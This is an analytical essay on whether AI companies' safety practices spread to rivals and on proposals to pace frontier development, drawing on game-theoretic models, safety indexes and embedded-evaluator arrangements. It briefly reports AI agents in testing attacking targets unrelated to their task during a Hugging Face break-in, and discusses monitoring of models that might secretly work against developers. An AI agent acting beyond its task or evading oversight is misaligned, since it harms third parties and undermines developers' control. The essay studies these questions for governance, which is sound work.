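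In the earlier example, five developers each have a 30% chance of finding a safety solution. If each developer that doesn't find one has a 50% chance of adopting another's, all five end up with a solution about 11% of the time. Making one developer certain to find a solution raises that chance to only 18%, while raising the adoption rate to 90% raises it to 60%. In this example, a company that makes its rivals readier to install safeguards does far more good than one that only improves its own research.

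### How a practice would spread

Amodei explains the strategy in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026. Anthropic publishes safety techniques that other companies can use, shows that responsible practices are compatible with success, and shares risk analyses that help the public oversee the industry. Amodei says the strategy does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

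Amodei's main example is recruiting. Anthropic has hired thousands of people, and many came because of one of its responsible practices. When candidates accept, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice led them to choose Anthropic. Once a few candidates have done this, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. He has sometimes seen customers and the media have a similar effect.

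This is plausible, since frontier developers compete for a small number of researchers and will notice if they lose several for the same reason. But competition for recruits can spread only practices that candidates can see. A candidate can check whether a company has published a safety policy, but not how hard its staff looked for a dangerous ability before reporting that a model lacked it. Amodei also doesn't name a practice here or say how many candidates mentioned one. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, suggests in a December 2026 response to the essay that some candidates may praise a practice to seem like a good fit for Anthropic. Other companies would then overestimate how much recruits care about it, though he thinks the effect is usually good.

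Legislation can reach companies that don't care what recruits think. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei says that Anthropic supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that require developers to be more open about safety. He is encouraged that other companies have come to support positions Anthropic has held for years, but he argues that openness is no longer enough.

### Written safety policies

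Frontier safety policies are the longest-running example of imitation. In a typical policy, a company names the dangerous capabilities it will test for and the safeguards it will add if a model comes close to having them. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, proposed the idea in 2023. Anthropic's first version dates from that September, according to METR's *Published company policies*. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also had detailed policies by August 2024, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024).

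In May 2024, at a government summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish such policies, and four more joined later. Twelve of the 20 had done so by December 2025, when METR updated its comparison, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It lists six that had published nothing, including Mistral, MiniMax and Z.ai. Of the other two, IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung's document covered AI that runs on devices.

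The 12 policies have a lot in common. Most cover biological weapons and cyberattacks, and half cover the automation of AI research. The table shows how many contain each element METR looked for.

| Element | Policies, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards for released models | 12 |
| Some form of accountability | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
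| Timing or frequency of tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing that tries to draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |

All 12 companies explain how they will revise their policies, but only eight say when they would halt development. Companies seem to have been slower to copy the commitments that could cost them most, although 11 of them promise to protect model weights, which is expensive. The comparison also predates 2026, when several companies weakened their promises to pause.

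Some governments have since made these policies compulsory. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. In the European Union, companies that sign the Code of Practice under the AI Act must give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. A company that would never have copied Anthropic voluntarily may now have to write a policy, though it can still decide much of what to promise.

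#### What the policies are worth

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the 12 policies for SaferAI, an organization that assesses how AI companies manage risk. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest for governance, where the best practices together would earn 75% and the median is 20%. For example, Anthropic was the only company to describe in detail a role like an executive risk officer. Other companies could create such a role without any scientific breakthrough, but by late 2025 most had not. However, the policies were still fairly new, and companies need time to copy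 each other's practices.

Stelling and colleagues graded the companies' written policies, so the scores may not reflect how carefully the companies act. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes closer to measuring conduct. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence and the companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic ranked first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives their scores as 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01 out of 4. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

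In the first index, in 2024, Anthropic got a C and the other five companies got D+ or lower, according to IEEE Spectrum, quoted in the forum post *“Future of Life Institute” AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have since narrowed the gap, and by 2026 OpenAI had overtaken Anthropic on risk assessment, partly by running a broader set of tests. A race to the top among the leaders would look like this, but the evidence isn't strong, because reviewers choose their own weights and the list of companies has changed.

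Not every developer has improved. In July 2026 the institute found that Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral still had not published a framework. xAI had published one, but had no procedure connecting its danger thresholds to decisions about releasing a model. If one careless developer can cause a disaster, much of the danger remains despite better practice at three leading companies.

### Evaluators with an employee's access

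On 12 September 2026, in the first part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with nearly the same access as employees. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that rivals endorsed the essay within hours, Elon Musk after one hour, Sam Altman after two and a half, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that evening. Altman also promised that OpenAI would have independent evaluators with employee-level access, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

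The table compares Anthropic's original promise with what the two companies had arranged by early December.

| | Anthropic's promise in September | METR at Anthropic | Outside assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Desks, badges and company computers | Six people with laptops and office space | Apollo Research: six people for four months. Transluce: six weeks |
| Information | Access comparable to that of internal risk teams | Tools on a par with those of internal risk teams, with some exceptions | Selected material for each assessment |
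| Staff | Direct contact | Employees may share information as they would with a colleague | OpenAI selects or approves the staff whom Apollo and Transluce may consult |
| Publication | No editorial control by Anthropic | No veto, but redactions in narrow categories | Apollo will publish two reports, subject to redactions. Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models |

#### Anthropic

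Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports Amodei's promises, including that Anthropic would not remove findings just because they were unfavourable. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October, and Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) gives the terms. Employees may not share customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. If Anthropic redacts something, METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redaction was justified.

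METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Organizations in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need the company's approval to publish. Anthropic has also hired the consultancy Accenture as an embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

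Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison counts against Anthropic, because large banks get teams of examiners who follow procedures established over decades. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He would still rather have the arrangement than not, and wants Anthropic to add evaluators as its models become more capable.

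#### OpenAI

OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations on 16 November. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes their assignments:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anybody would notice.
- METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. A broader study of OpenAI's monitoring depends on a further agreement.
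- Transluce will judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

These projects are useful, but they don't fulfil Altman's promise. Mowshowitz points out that the assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that none is assigned to check whether the company follows its own safety rules. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for security reasons or to protect its intellectual property. Mother Jones' parent organization is suing OpenAI, but OpenAI itself acknowledges that METR's assignment is narrower than METR proposed. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also think the company has retreated from the promise.

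OpenAI calls this a first phase, and some of the access is a clear advance. Apollo will have four months, whereas the team investigating the Hugging Face break-in had only six days on site, according to Mother Jones. Apollo may also say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something an employee told it, and explain how a redaction limits its conclusions.

By December, Anthropic had done most of what it promised for one small team, while OpenAI had arranged several narrower investigations. Mowshowitz thinks neither company gives evaluators as much access as employees have, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. Both companies had given outsiders access before. METR lists a three-week test of Anthropic's internal monitoring, published in March 2026, and a similar test at OpenAI, published in October.

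### One more strong competitor

Critics object that a careful company at the front speeds up the race. Amodei acknowledges a tension, since a leading company has more influence over its rivals but also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz says that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and that it encourages other companies to do both.

In Gan's model, going from two evenly matched laboratories to three raises the probability of catastrophe from 53% to 75%, which means the cumulative hazard rises from about 0.76 to 1.39. The newcomer's example would have to remove a little under half of that hazard to bring the risk back to where it was, and more if rivals sped up because the race felt safer.

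The comparison may be unfair to Anthropic. Without Anthropic, its founders, staff and investors might have strengthened OpenAI or Google, leaving two faster laboratories. Amodei also says Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead to act responsibly. Outsiders can't easily confirm this. For example, Tech Trenches points out that only Anthropic's own documents show when its next training run was supposed to begin.

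### Copying the form without the substance

A rival can copy the visible parts of a practice and leave out the burdensome ones. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when describing major steps like pausing development. Several also measure risk relative to their competitors, so they could lower their standards together without breaking a promise.

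Making policies compulsory does not solve this problem and may worsen it. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework, which gives companies a reason to promise little. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a separate framework for the law while keeping its Responsible Scaling Policy. He doubts that anyone could write a risk-report requirement that xAI or Meta would find hard to game.

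Supporters can reply that even a weak copy of a safety practice gives outsiders something to criticize. Altman had made a specific promise and Anthropic had already given METR more, so critics could list what OpenAI's agreements lacked. Mowshowitz also values the risk reports Anthropic and OpenAI publish, which often contain facts that are alarming or embarrassing to the company. Public comparison can push a company to turn a nominal safety practice into a real one, if outsiders learn enough to compare.

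### How high the top is

Even if companies imitated their rivals perfectly, they would only reach the best existing practice. If every company matched Anthropic's policy, all would score 34% on SaferAI's criteria, and if each copied the best of all the others, they would score 54%. In the Future of Life Institute's index, no company scored above C- on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling far more capable systems. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's "top" woefully inadequate, so he thinks it is a poor reason to speed up the race.

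Low scores don't prove that the present standard is dangerous. Stelling and colleagues say such scores may be natural for a field much younger than aviation or nuclear power. A leader can also raise the standard by adopting a new practice, as Anthropic did with embedded evaluators.

Much of the disagreement comes from different views of the technical problem. Mowshowitz argues that the strategy makes sense only if careful work and moderate caution can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Amodei believes they can, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. If he is right, spreading good practice could prevent most of the harm. But if controlling a superintelligent system requires a discovery nobody has made, five companies could adopt every known safeguard and still fail. Amodei no longer relies only on setting an example, and now wants Congress to require embedded evaluators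 and other safeguards.

### Leading from second place

A company might be able to influence its rivals without being first. Amodei says in a footnote that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead. Mowshowitz takes this as a reason for Anthropic to hold back, since it could keep much of its influence even in second place.

Some influential practices have come from outside the leading company. METR, which has never sold a frontier model, proposed safety policies. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that in November 2026 OpenAI published figures on how the perplexity of its models had improved over time and asked other companies to do the same. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so these figures could help outsiders judge how fast developers are advancing.

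A company far behind the frontier would have less influence. Ambitious researchers might not want to work there, and rivals could say that it was careful only because it had little to lose. Its safety staff would have no frontier models of their own to study. But these are reasons to stay close to the front, which a company could do while trailing the leader by a month or two. The lead has changed often since 2024, so recruits are used to seeing strong companies in second place.

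### What would have happened anyway

It is hard to tell how much Anthropic has changed its rivals, because other pressures pushed them in the same direction. METR was promoting safety policies before most companies had one, and governments obtained the promises at Seoul. In September 2026 Altman was responding to Amodei's essay, but also to public alarm about the Hugging Face break-in and to members of Congress who wanted to act before the midterm elections. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that when OpenAI announced its four assessors, it said they supported its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz notes that the announcement did not mention Altman's pledge.

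No one can observe how the industry would have developed without Anthropic. It might have had weaker safety policies, but it might also have reached today's capabilities later. Judging whether the strategy has reduced total risk requires estimating both effects, and evidence that rivals copied a safety practice helps estimate only the first.

Records of how rivals made their decisions would be more informative than the order of their announcements. If the recruiting mechanism works as Amodei describes, companies should have notes from candidates who turned them down, followed by internal discussions about adopting the practice. California has sued OpenAI over its safety record, and the case might make some such documents public. Anthropic could also publish how many recruits named each practice, and when.

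Researchers could also look at which companies copied Anthropic's practices. If competition for staff drives the copying, companies that often compete with Anthropic for staff should adopt its practices sooner than those that rarely do, and should be more willing to drop a practice after Anthropic drops it. So far, Anthropic's closest American rivals have copied more than Mistral or the Chinese developers have, but the two groups also face different governments and public pressure.

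OpenAI's next agreements with outside assessors may provide a small test of whether it imitates Anthropic. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with access to more models and to information about how test results affect release decisions. If OpenAI also expands other assessors' access, before any law requires it and after losing recruits who cite METR's position at Anthropic, imitation would be a likely explanation.

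## The view that rivals should work under a shared speed limit

A shared speed limit would hold all the separate developers to the same pace. In Gan's model, this rule lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 6%. Supporters call this pacing, meaning that developers deliberately slow gains in capability so that safety research and institutions can keep up. Unlike a pause, pacing lets development continue. It also binds companies that would never follow a careful rival's example, which the race to the top does not do.

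### How the proposal developed

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that asked the US government to back international work on tools for controlling how fast AI advances. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) describe the statement in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, an economic analysis of when rivals would slow down.

Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build the next generation of AI, and which he wrote had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The second was the break-in at Hugging Face, where a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

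Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. Researchers can learn more from today's models, so he believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists the other work he would use the time for: better monitoring and containment, research into what happens inside models, and tests that a powerful model could not evade.

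His plan had three steps. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, developers in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek similar terms with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Its signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. No court can enforce its terms on internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. It also sets no speed limit, so a company could meet all the terms while training new models as fast as its chips allowed.

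On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on superintelligence, and Amodei published five principles for a law. The table draws on Amodei's essay and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

| Principle | What the law would require | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using one internally, and public reports of serious incidents | Small |
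| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed outsiders, with power to block a model that poses an unacceptable risk | Depends on how often the government blocks a model |
| Embedded evaluators | Access for outsiders similar to an employee's | None directly, but makes limits easier to check |
| Limit on self-improvement | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help to improve later ones | A fixed minimum delay, which an agency could extend |
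| Pacing | No training or deployment past set levels of capability without matching gains in safety and security | Depends on the levels, which Amodei does not specify |

The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Diario TI reports that Amodei wants compliance to be mandatory, as in aviation and medicine, because one company that refused could endanger the public. He would let states pass stricter laws in most areas. States have led AI regulation so far (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Companies that obeyed the new law would still be liable for harm caused by their carelessness.

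### How much a waiting period would slow development

Without a waiting period, a developer can use a new model to help build its successor as soon as training ends. This help is already valuable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* cites a finding by METR that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI assistance. Under Amodei's rule, researchers would not be able to use the newest model for two or three months, except for safety work.

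Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself and says it may lengthen the wait. The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks 14 days is absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that there will be six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, while six waits at the legal minimum of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months.

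The real delay would probably be shorter, because researchers would keep working with the previous model during each wait. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimates the effect with the project's forecasting model in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). Lifland assumes that the 60- to 90-day rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. Under these assumptions, the rule would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. If Anthropic's 14-day wait applied throughout this period instead, the delays would be about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These are medians of wide distributions, so the true effect could be much larger or smaller.

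Other models suggest that a delay much longer than a few months would be needed. In Gan's model, which assumes a much higher risk than many researchers do, even the best rule that delayed arrival by up to a year left a 47% probability of catastrophe. Lifland supports the waiting period but wants a longer one.

#### Capability thresholds or limits on computing power

Amodei's fifth principle could have a much larger effect than the waiting period, or almost none. A developer might have to stop for years if regulators set the thresholds low and demanded strong evidence of safety, but might never have to stop if they set the thresholds high or accepted weak evidence.

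Lifland would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research. Inspectors can measure computing power, but they would have to judge whether a model's safety had kept up with its abilities. He doubts that anyone can avoid disputes over such judgments, given the current state of risk assessment, but he still wants the government to have the power to block models.

Thresholds have the clear advantage of rewarding safety research, because a developer that made its models safer could move ahead sooner. A limit on computing power would hold back careful and careless companies equally, and regulators would have to keep lowering it as better algorithms got more out of each chip.

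#### People who want more than pacing

Some critics think any pace is too fast for now. Häggström compares the industry to a car driving through fog near the Grand Canyon and says it should stop. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to permanently outlaw superintelligence.

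Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined. If he would, he and the critics mainly disagree about whether a worldwide agreement is possible; otherwise, they disagree about how dangerous AI is.

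### When rivals would slow down by themselves

A speed limit would be much easier to maintain if the companies preferred it to racing. Fudenberg and Koh ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down to a safe pace without a government forcing them to.

At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between zero and full speed. The frontier is the more advanced firm's capability. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed fraction g of full speed, whatever the firms do. A disaster can happen only while the frontier is above the threshold, and its chance at any moment stays the same or grows as the gap widens. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, even if only one of them crossed the threshold.

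A firm developing at full speed makes its own profit grow at rate α and its rival's shrink at a lower rate β. If two firms race side by side, both firms' profits therefore grow at the rate α - β. If they pace instead, both develop at speed g, so the frontier stays on the threshold and profits grow more slowly but without risk.

Suppose that α is 30% a year, β is 20%, the firms discount future profits by 15% a year, and safety advances at half of full speed. Suppose also that the risk of disaster is the same at any distance above the threshold. These numbers are invented, but the formulas are Fudenberg and Koh's. If h is the yearly hazard, a firm's expected profits are worth the following multiples of its current yearly profit:

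- Both race: 1/(0.15 - 0.10 + h)
- Both pace: 1/(0.15 - 0.05) = 10

| Yearly hazard above the threshold | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14.3 | 10 | Racing only |
| 10% | 6.7 | 10 | Racing or pacing |
| 20% | 4.0 | 10 | Pacing |

Both firms do better by pacing when the hazard exceeds (1-g)(α-β), which is 5% here. Below that level, either firm would gain by breaking away and racing, so they cannot pace for long.

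Pacing is not guaranteed when the hazard is above 5%, because a firm may expect its rival to race regardless. If a firm that is slightly ahead and at the threshold slows down alone, its profit growth falls by (1-g)α, or 15 percentage points a year, and it avoids the danger only until its rival passes it. It therefore slows down alone only if the hazard is above 15%. When both firms slow down, each gets back 10 of those points because its rival takes profits from it less quickly, which lowers the cutoff to 5%.

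Between the two cutoffs, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down against a determined racer and later resumes racing ends up only about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced all along. That small loss is enough to keep both firms racing, although both would prefer to pace. A common rule could help a great deal here because it would give each firm reason to expect the other to pace, and neither would then want to break the rule.

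Above the second cutoff, permanent racing is no longer stable, because a leader gains by slowing down even against a rival that never does.

#### What makes pacing easier

Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs. If safety advanced at 80% of full speed instead of 50%, the cutoffs in the example would fall from 5% and 15% to 2% and 6%. The firms would give up less growth by staying within the threshold, so they would be willing to do it at a lower level of danger. Patient firms are also more willing to pace if the hazard rises as the frontier moves further above safety, because they give more weight to the later, more dangerous part of a race.

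The starting point also matters, because if the frontier is already above the threshold, the firms must stop and wait for safety to catch up while their existing systems remain dangerous. With a 20% hazard, two evenly matched firms in the example would pause if the wait was shorter than about five years, and otherwise would race on and accept the danger. With a 10% hazard, they would pause only if the wait was shorter than about three years. Companies that put off slowing down may therefore reach a point where none of them is willing to pause.

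Firms can also keep each other pacing by threatening to race. Both pace at first, but if either departs from the agreed path, both race from then on. Fudenberg and Koh show that when the hazard is below the second cutoff, this threat is credible and can sustain permanent pacing whenever both firms prefer pacing to racing.

#### Hidden capabilities

In the model so far, each firm can see exactly how advanced its rival is. Real developers, however, often keep their strongest systems in-house for months. In another version of the model, a rival sees a firm's progress only when the firm deploys the result, after a fixed lag. A firm can then break the agreement, race in secret and build a lead before its rival can respond. If safety advances at half of full speed, a six-month lag lets the cheating firm get ahead by three months' worth of full-speed progress. The rival may then start racing too,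 but at equal speeds it will never close the gap.

In the example, when the hazard is 6%, the firms can keep pacing only if the lag is no longer than about a year. At 5.5%, the limit is about six months. Above the second cutoff, they can pace with any lag, because breaking away is too dangerous to be worth it. But whenever there is a lag, the firms could also both race, although Fudenberg and Koh use a weaker test of stability for this result.

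They conclude that companies could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, perhaps through embedded evaluators. This version of the model probably understates the need for openness. It assumes that a system poses no danger until its developer deploys it, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing.

#### Limits of the result

The firms in this model weigh only their own profits. If the hazard were 4% a year, they would race, and the probability of disaster within ten years would be about 33%. A risk that two companies would accept may therefore be far too high for everyone else, and the public would need a law to enforce a slower pace. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted society's losses.

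Both firms in the model also know where the safety threshold is and how dangerous it is to cross. In reality, developers disagree about both. A company that thinks the hazard is 2% will want to race even if its rival thinks it is 20%. The model has only two firms, so it offers little evidence about whether five could keep an agreement that the most optimistic of them might break.

An earlier paper by the same two economists, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), is less encouraging. In its model, a firm that stops cannot start again, so stopping first is much riskier. When the danger is high, each firm would like to stop if its rival does. But if the firms can't observe each other well, they end up in a war of attrition, each holding out in the hope that the other will stop first. An agreement may therefore be easier to start if firms can leave it when others cheat.

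### Why shared ruin might restrain nobody

Fudenberg and Koh find that enough danger makes rivals slow down, but David Tan, in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds that no amount of danger does, because a disaster harms the loser of the race as much as the winner.

Suppose deploying AGI costs a developer 10 and the system is safe with probability 80%. If it is safe, the first developer to deploy gains V and the second gets nothing. If it is unsafe, both lose 1,000. The first developer expects 0.8V - 200 - 10 and the second expects -200. Both face the same expected loss of 200, so it doesn't affect the choice between leading and following. Leading is better whenever 0.8V exceeds 10, which means V is above 12.5.

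But the first developer expects to come out ahead overall only if V is above 262.5. Tan calls the range between 12.5 and 262.5 the suicide region, where each developer deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. If the loss from the disaster were 2,000 instead of 1,000, the upper limit would rise to 512.5 but the lower limit would stay at 12.5, so the region would grow without developers becoming more careful.

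In nuclear deterrence, by contrast, a country that doesn't launch a first strike keeps the peace, so holding back is worth about zero instead of -200. With the same numbers, a first strike would be worthwhile only if the prize were above 262.5, and this threshold rises with the damage a war would do.

The two models of AI development differ mainly in whether holding back can prevent the disaster. Tan studies a race that is already under way and assumes the rival will accelerate. If one developer waits, the other deploys an equally dangerous system, so waiting gains nothing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a developer can see its rival slow down and do the same, and if both slow down, the danger disappears. Tan draws a similar contrast with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players choose whether to cooperate before the race begins and can keep to a safe agreement if the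 danger outweighs the advantage of being first.

Tan also assumes that the winner takes nearly everything, but the cancellation does not depend on this. If the second developer got a fifth of the prize, leading would be less attractive, but the expected loss from a disaster would still be the same for both developers.

Neither assumption clearly fits today's developers. They release models every few weeks or months and can respond to one another's announcements, which is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's setting. But if one company thought its next system would give it lasting control over its rivals, it would face a decision much more like the one Tan describes. An agreement might therefore hold for several years and then fail at the most dangerous point.

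A developer that trusts itself more than its rival has another reason to hurry. If it thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70% chance, reaching AGI first avoids an expected loss of 100. That exceeds the deployment cost of 10, so it would deploy even if AGI were worth nothing to it. The developers most afraid of a disaster may therefore be the hardest to restrain individually. A rule that also restrained the distrusted rival would remove much of this pressure.

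Tan predicts that smaller disasters will not slow the race either, because the prize for winning will be just as large. The Hugging Face break-in helped persuade Amodei to call for a shared limit, but this is only a partial counterexample because calling for a limit is much easier than obeying one.

### Antitrust

Competition law makes it harder for companies to agree on a limit by themselves. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement among leading developers to delay training their next models could look like a cartel's promise to restrict supply, even if their motive was safety. In his September essay, Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support. NDTV Profit reports that he suggests limited exemptions for cooperation on safety.

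US antitrust regulators have reassured companies about sharing information before. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that companies could usually share technical information about cyberthreats without breaking antitrust law. They reasoned that a description of malicious software is very different from information about a company's prices, output or business plans.

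This precedent fits some parts of pacing better than others. Developers could probably rely on similar reasoning to warn each other that agents had escaped from a particular kind of test environment. An agreement on a schedule for training runs is much closer to what the 2014 statement left out, because such a schedule is a business plan. Companies might also reveal commercial secrets while discussing how to carry it out.

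A binding rule would avoid most of the antitrust problem. If Congress or a regulator with clear authority imposed a 90-day wait, each developer could obey it without agreeing on anything with its competitors, and American law generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for a rule. Antitrust is therefore a strong reason to prefer a binding rule to a private agreement, but not much of an objection to pacing itself. Until such a rule exists, companies that want to slow down have to do so separately.

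### The charge of protecting incumbents

Some critics suspect that the leading companies want regulation to keep out competitors. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to its own advantage. Fudenberg and Koh cite the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz among critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. Horowitz also has an interest in the question, because his firm invests in AI startups.

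Part of the charge is plausible. Tests, audits and legal staff cost roughly the same for a small developer as for a large one, so they take a larger share of the small developer's budget. Established companies also know more about current models than regulators do, and may shape the thresholds to suit their own products. A shared slowdown could even raise their profits, because training is very expensive and companies that all trained less often could save money without losing customers to one another.

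A speed limit at the frontier would hurt incumbents, however, because it would restrict the companies that are ahead while a follower could keep developing at full speed until it reached them. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing requires the leader to slow down and the follower to catch up. A leader that wanted only to protect its position would prefer a rule that required newcomers to get a costly licence over one that limited its own best models.

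Amodei would exempt smaller companies, which answers much of the concern about startups that build products or modest models. The exemption helps less when a company wants to join the frontier, since the company would have to meet the full requirements just as it became a serious competitor. Legislators could reduce this burden by publicly funding the tests. They could also have independent officials set the thresholds, and require the government to publish its reasons whenever it blocked a model.

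The motives of a rule's supporters don't determine whether it would work. A limit could prevent a disaster and also make OpenAI and Anthropic richer. But critics are right that the public should be able to tell these effects apart. This is easier if the law states the limit openly than if a few companies negotiate it with officials in private.

### Checking that everyone complies

Inspectors could confirm fairly easily that a company had waited to release a model, but they would find it much harder to confirm that nobody had used the model for capability research in the meantime. Amodei describes self-improvement as a broad spectrum, and his rule needs a line somewhere along it. At one end, AI writes code to filter data or makes calculations on chips more efficient, as it has for years. At the other, a model builds its successor without human involvement.

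The exemption for safety work makes that line harder to enforce, because an agent that finds faults in a training environment may make the next model both safer and more capable. Regulators would also have to decide when a model is "significantly" more capable than the last one. A company could try to avoid the wait by improving its model in many small steps, none of them significant on its own. Lifland's estimate assumes that the rule covers every incremental improvement, so a rule with this loophole would achieve less.

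Embedded evaluators could examine records of what each model had worked on, and a limit on computing power would let inspectors check the chips as well. Neither method is enough if a company hides a data center or misleads the evaluators. Mowshowitz asks Amodei to explain how mandatory tests would have real consequences.

Good monitoring may also be less effective at the end of a race than at the beginning. *Strategic Preemption* argues that verification slows research during development but destabilizes the final "breakout" stage, when a developer might gain more by suddenly breaking the agreement than by keeping it. Tan proposes sharing the prize to reduce the winner's gain and the other developers' fear of losing.

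### Chinese developers

An American law can't bind developers in China, so the United States could lose its lead if it slowed down alone for long enough. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are about eight or nine months behind, counting the time that American companies keep models in-house. Lifland expects a 60- to 90-day waiting period to delay the most capable systems by 3.5 to 5 months, or about half of that lead. A slowdown of a year or more would eliminate the lead unless China also slowed down.

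Chinese developers might slow down somewhat even without an agreement, because a slower American frontier would give them less to copy. But it would also give them more time to catch up.

Amodei would combine domestic limits with controls meant to protect the United States' lead over China. Diario TI reports that these controls would cover chip exports and China's remote use of foreign data centers. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. He thinks the lead is larger than Amodei believes, especially if it is measured by China's ability to advance the frontier by itself.

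Lifland thinks the lead is far too short. He believes developers would need many years to make the risk very low, so the United States would probably need a deal with China. He would begin with an American pause, partly to show that the government was serious. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have American developers resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the United States tried to slow China down by other means.

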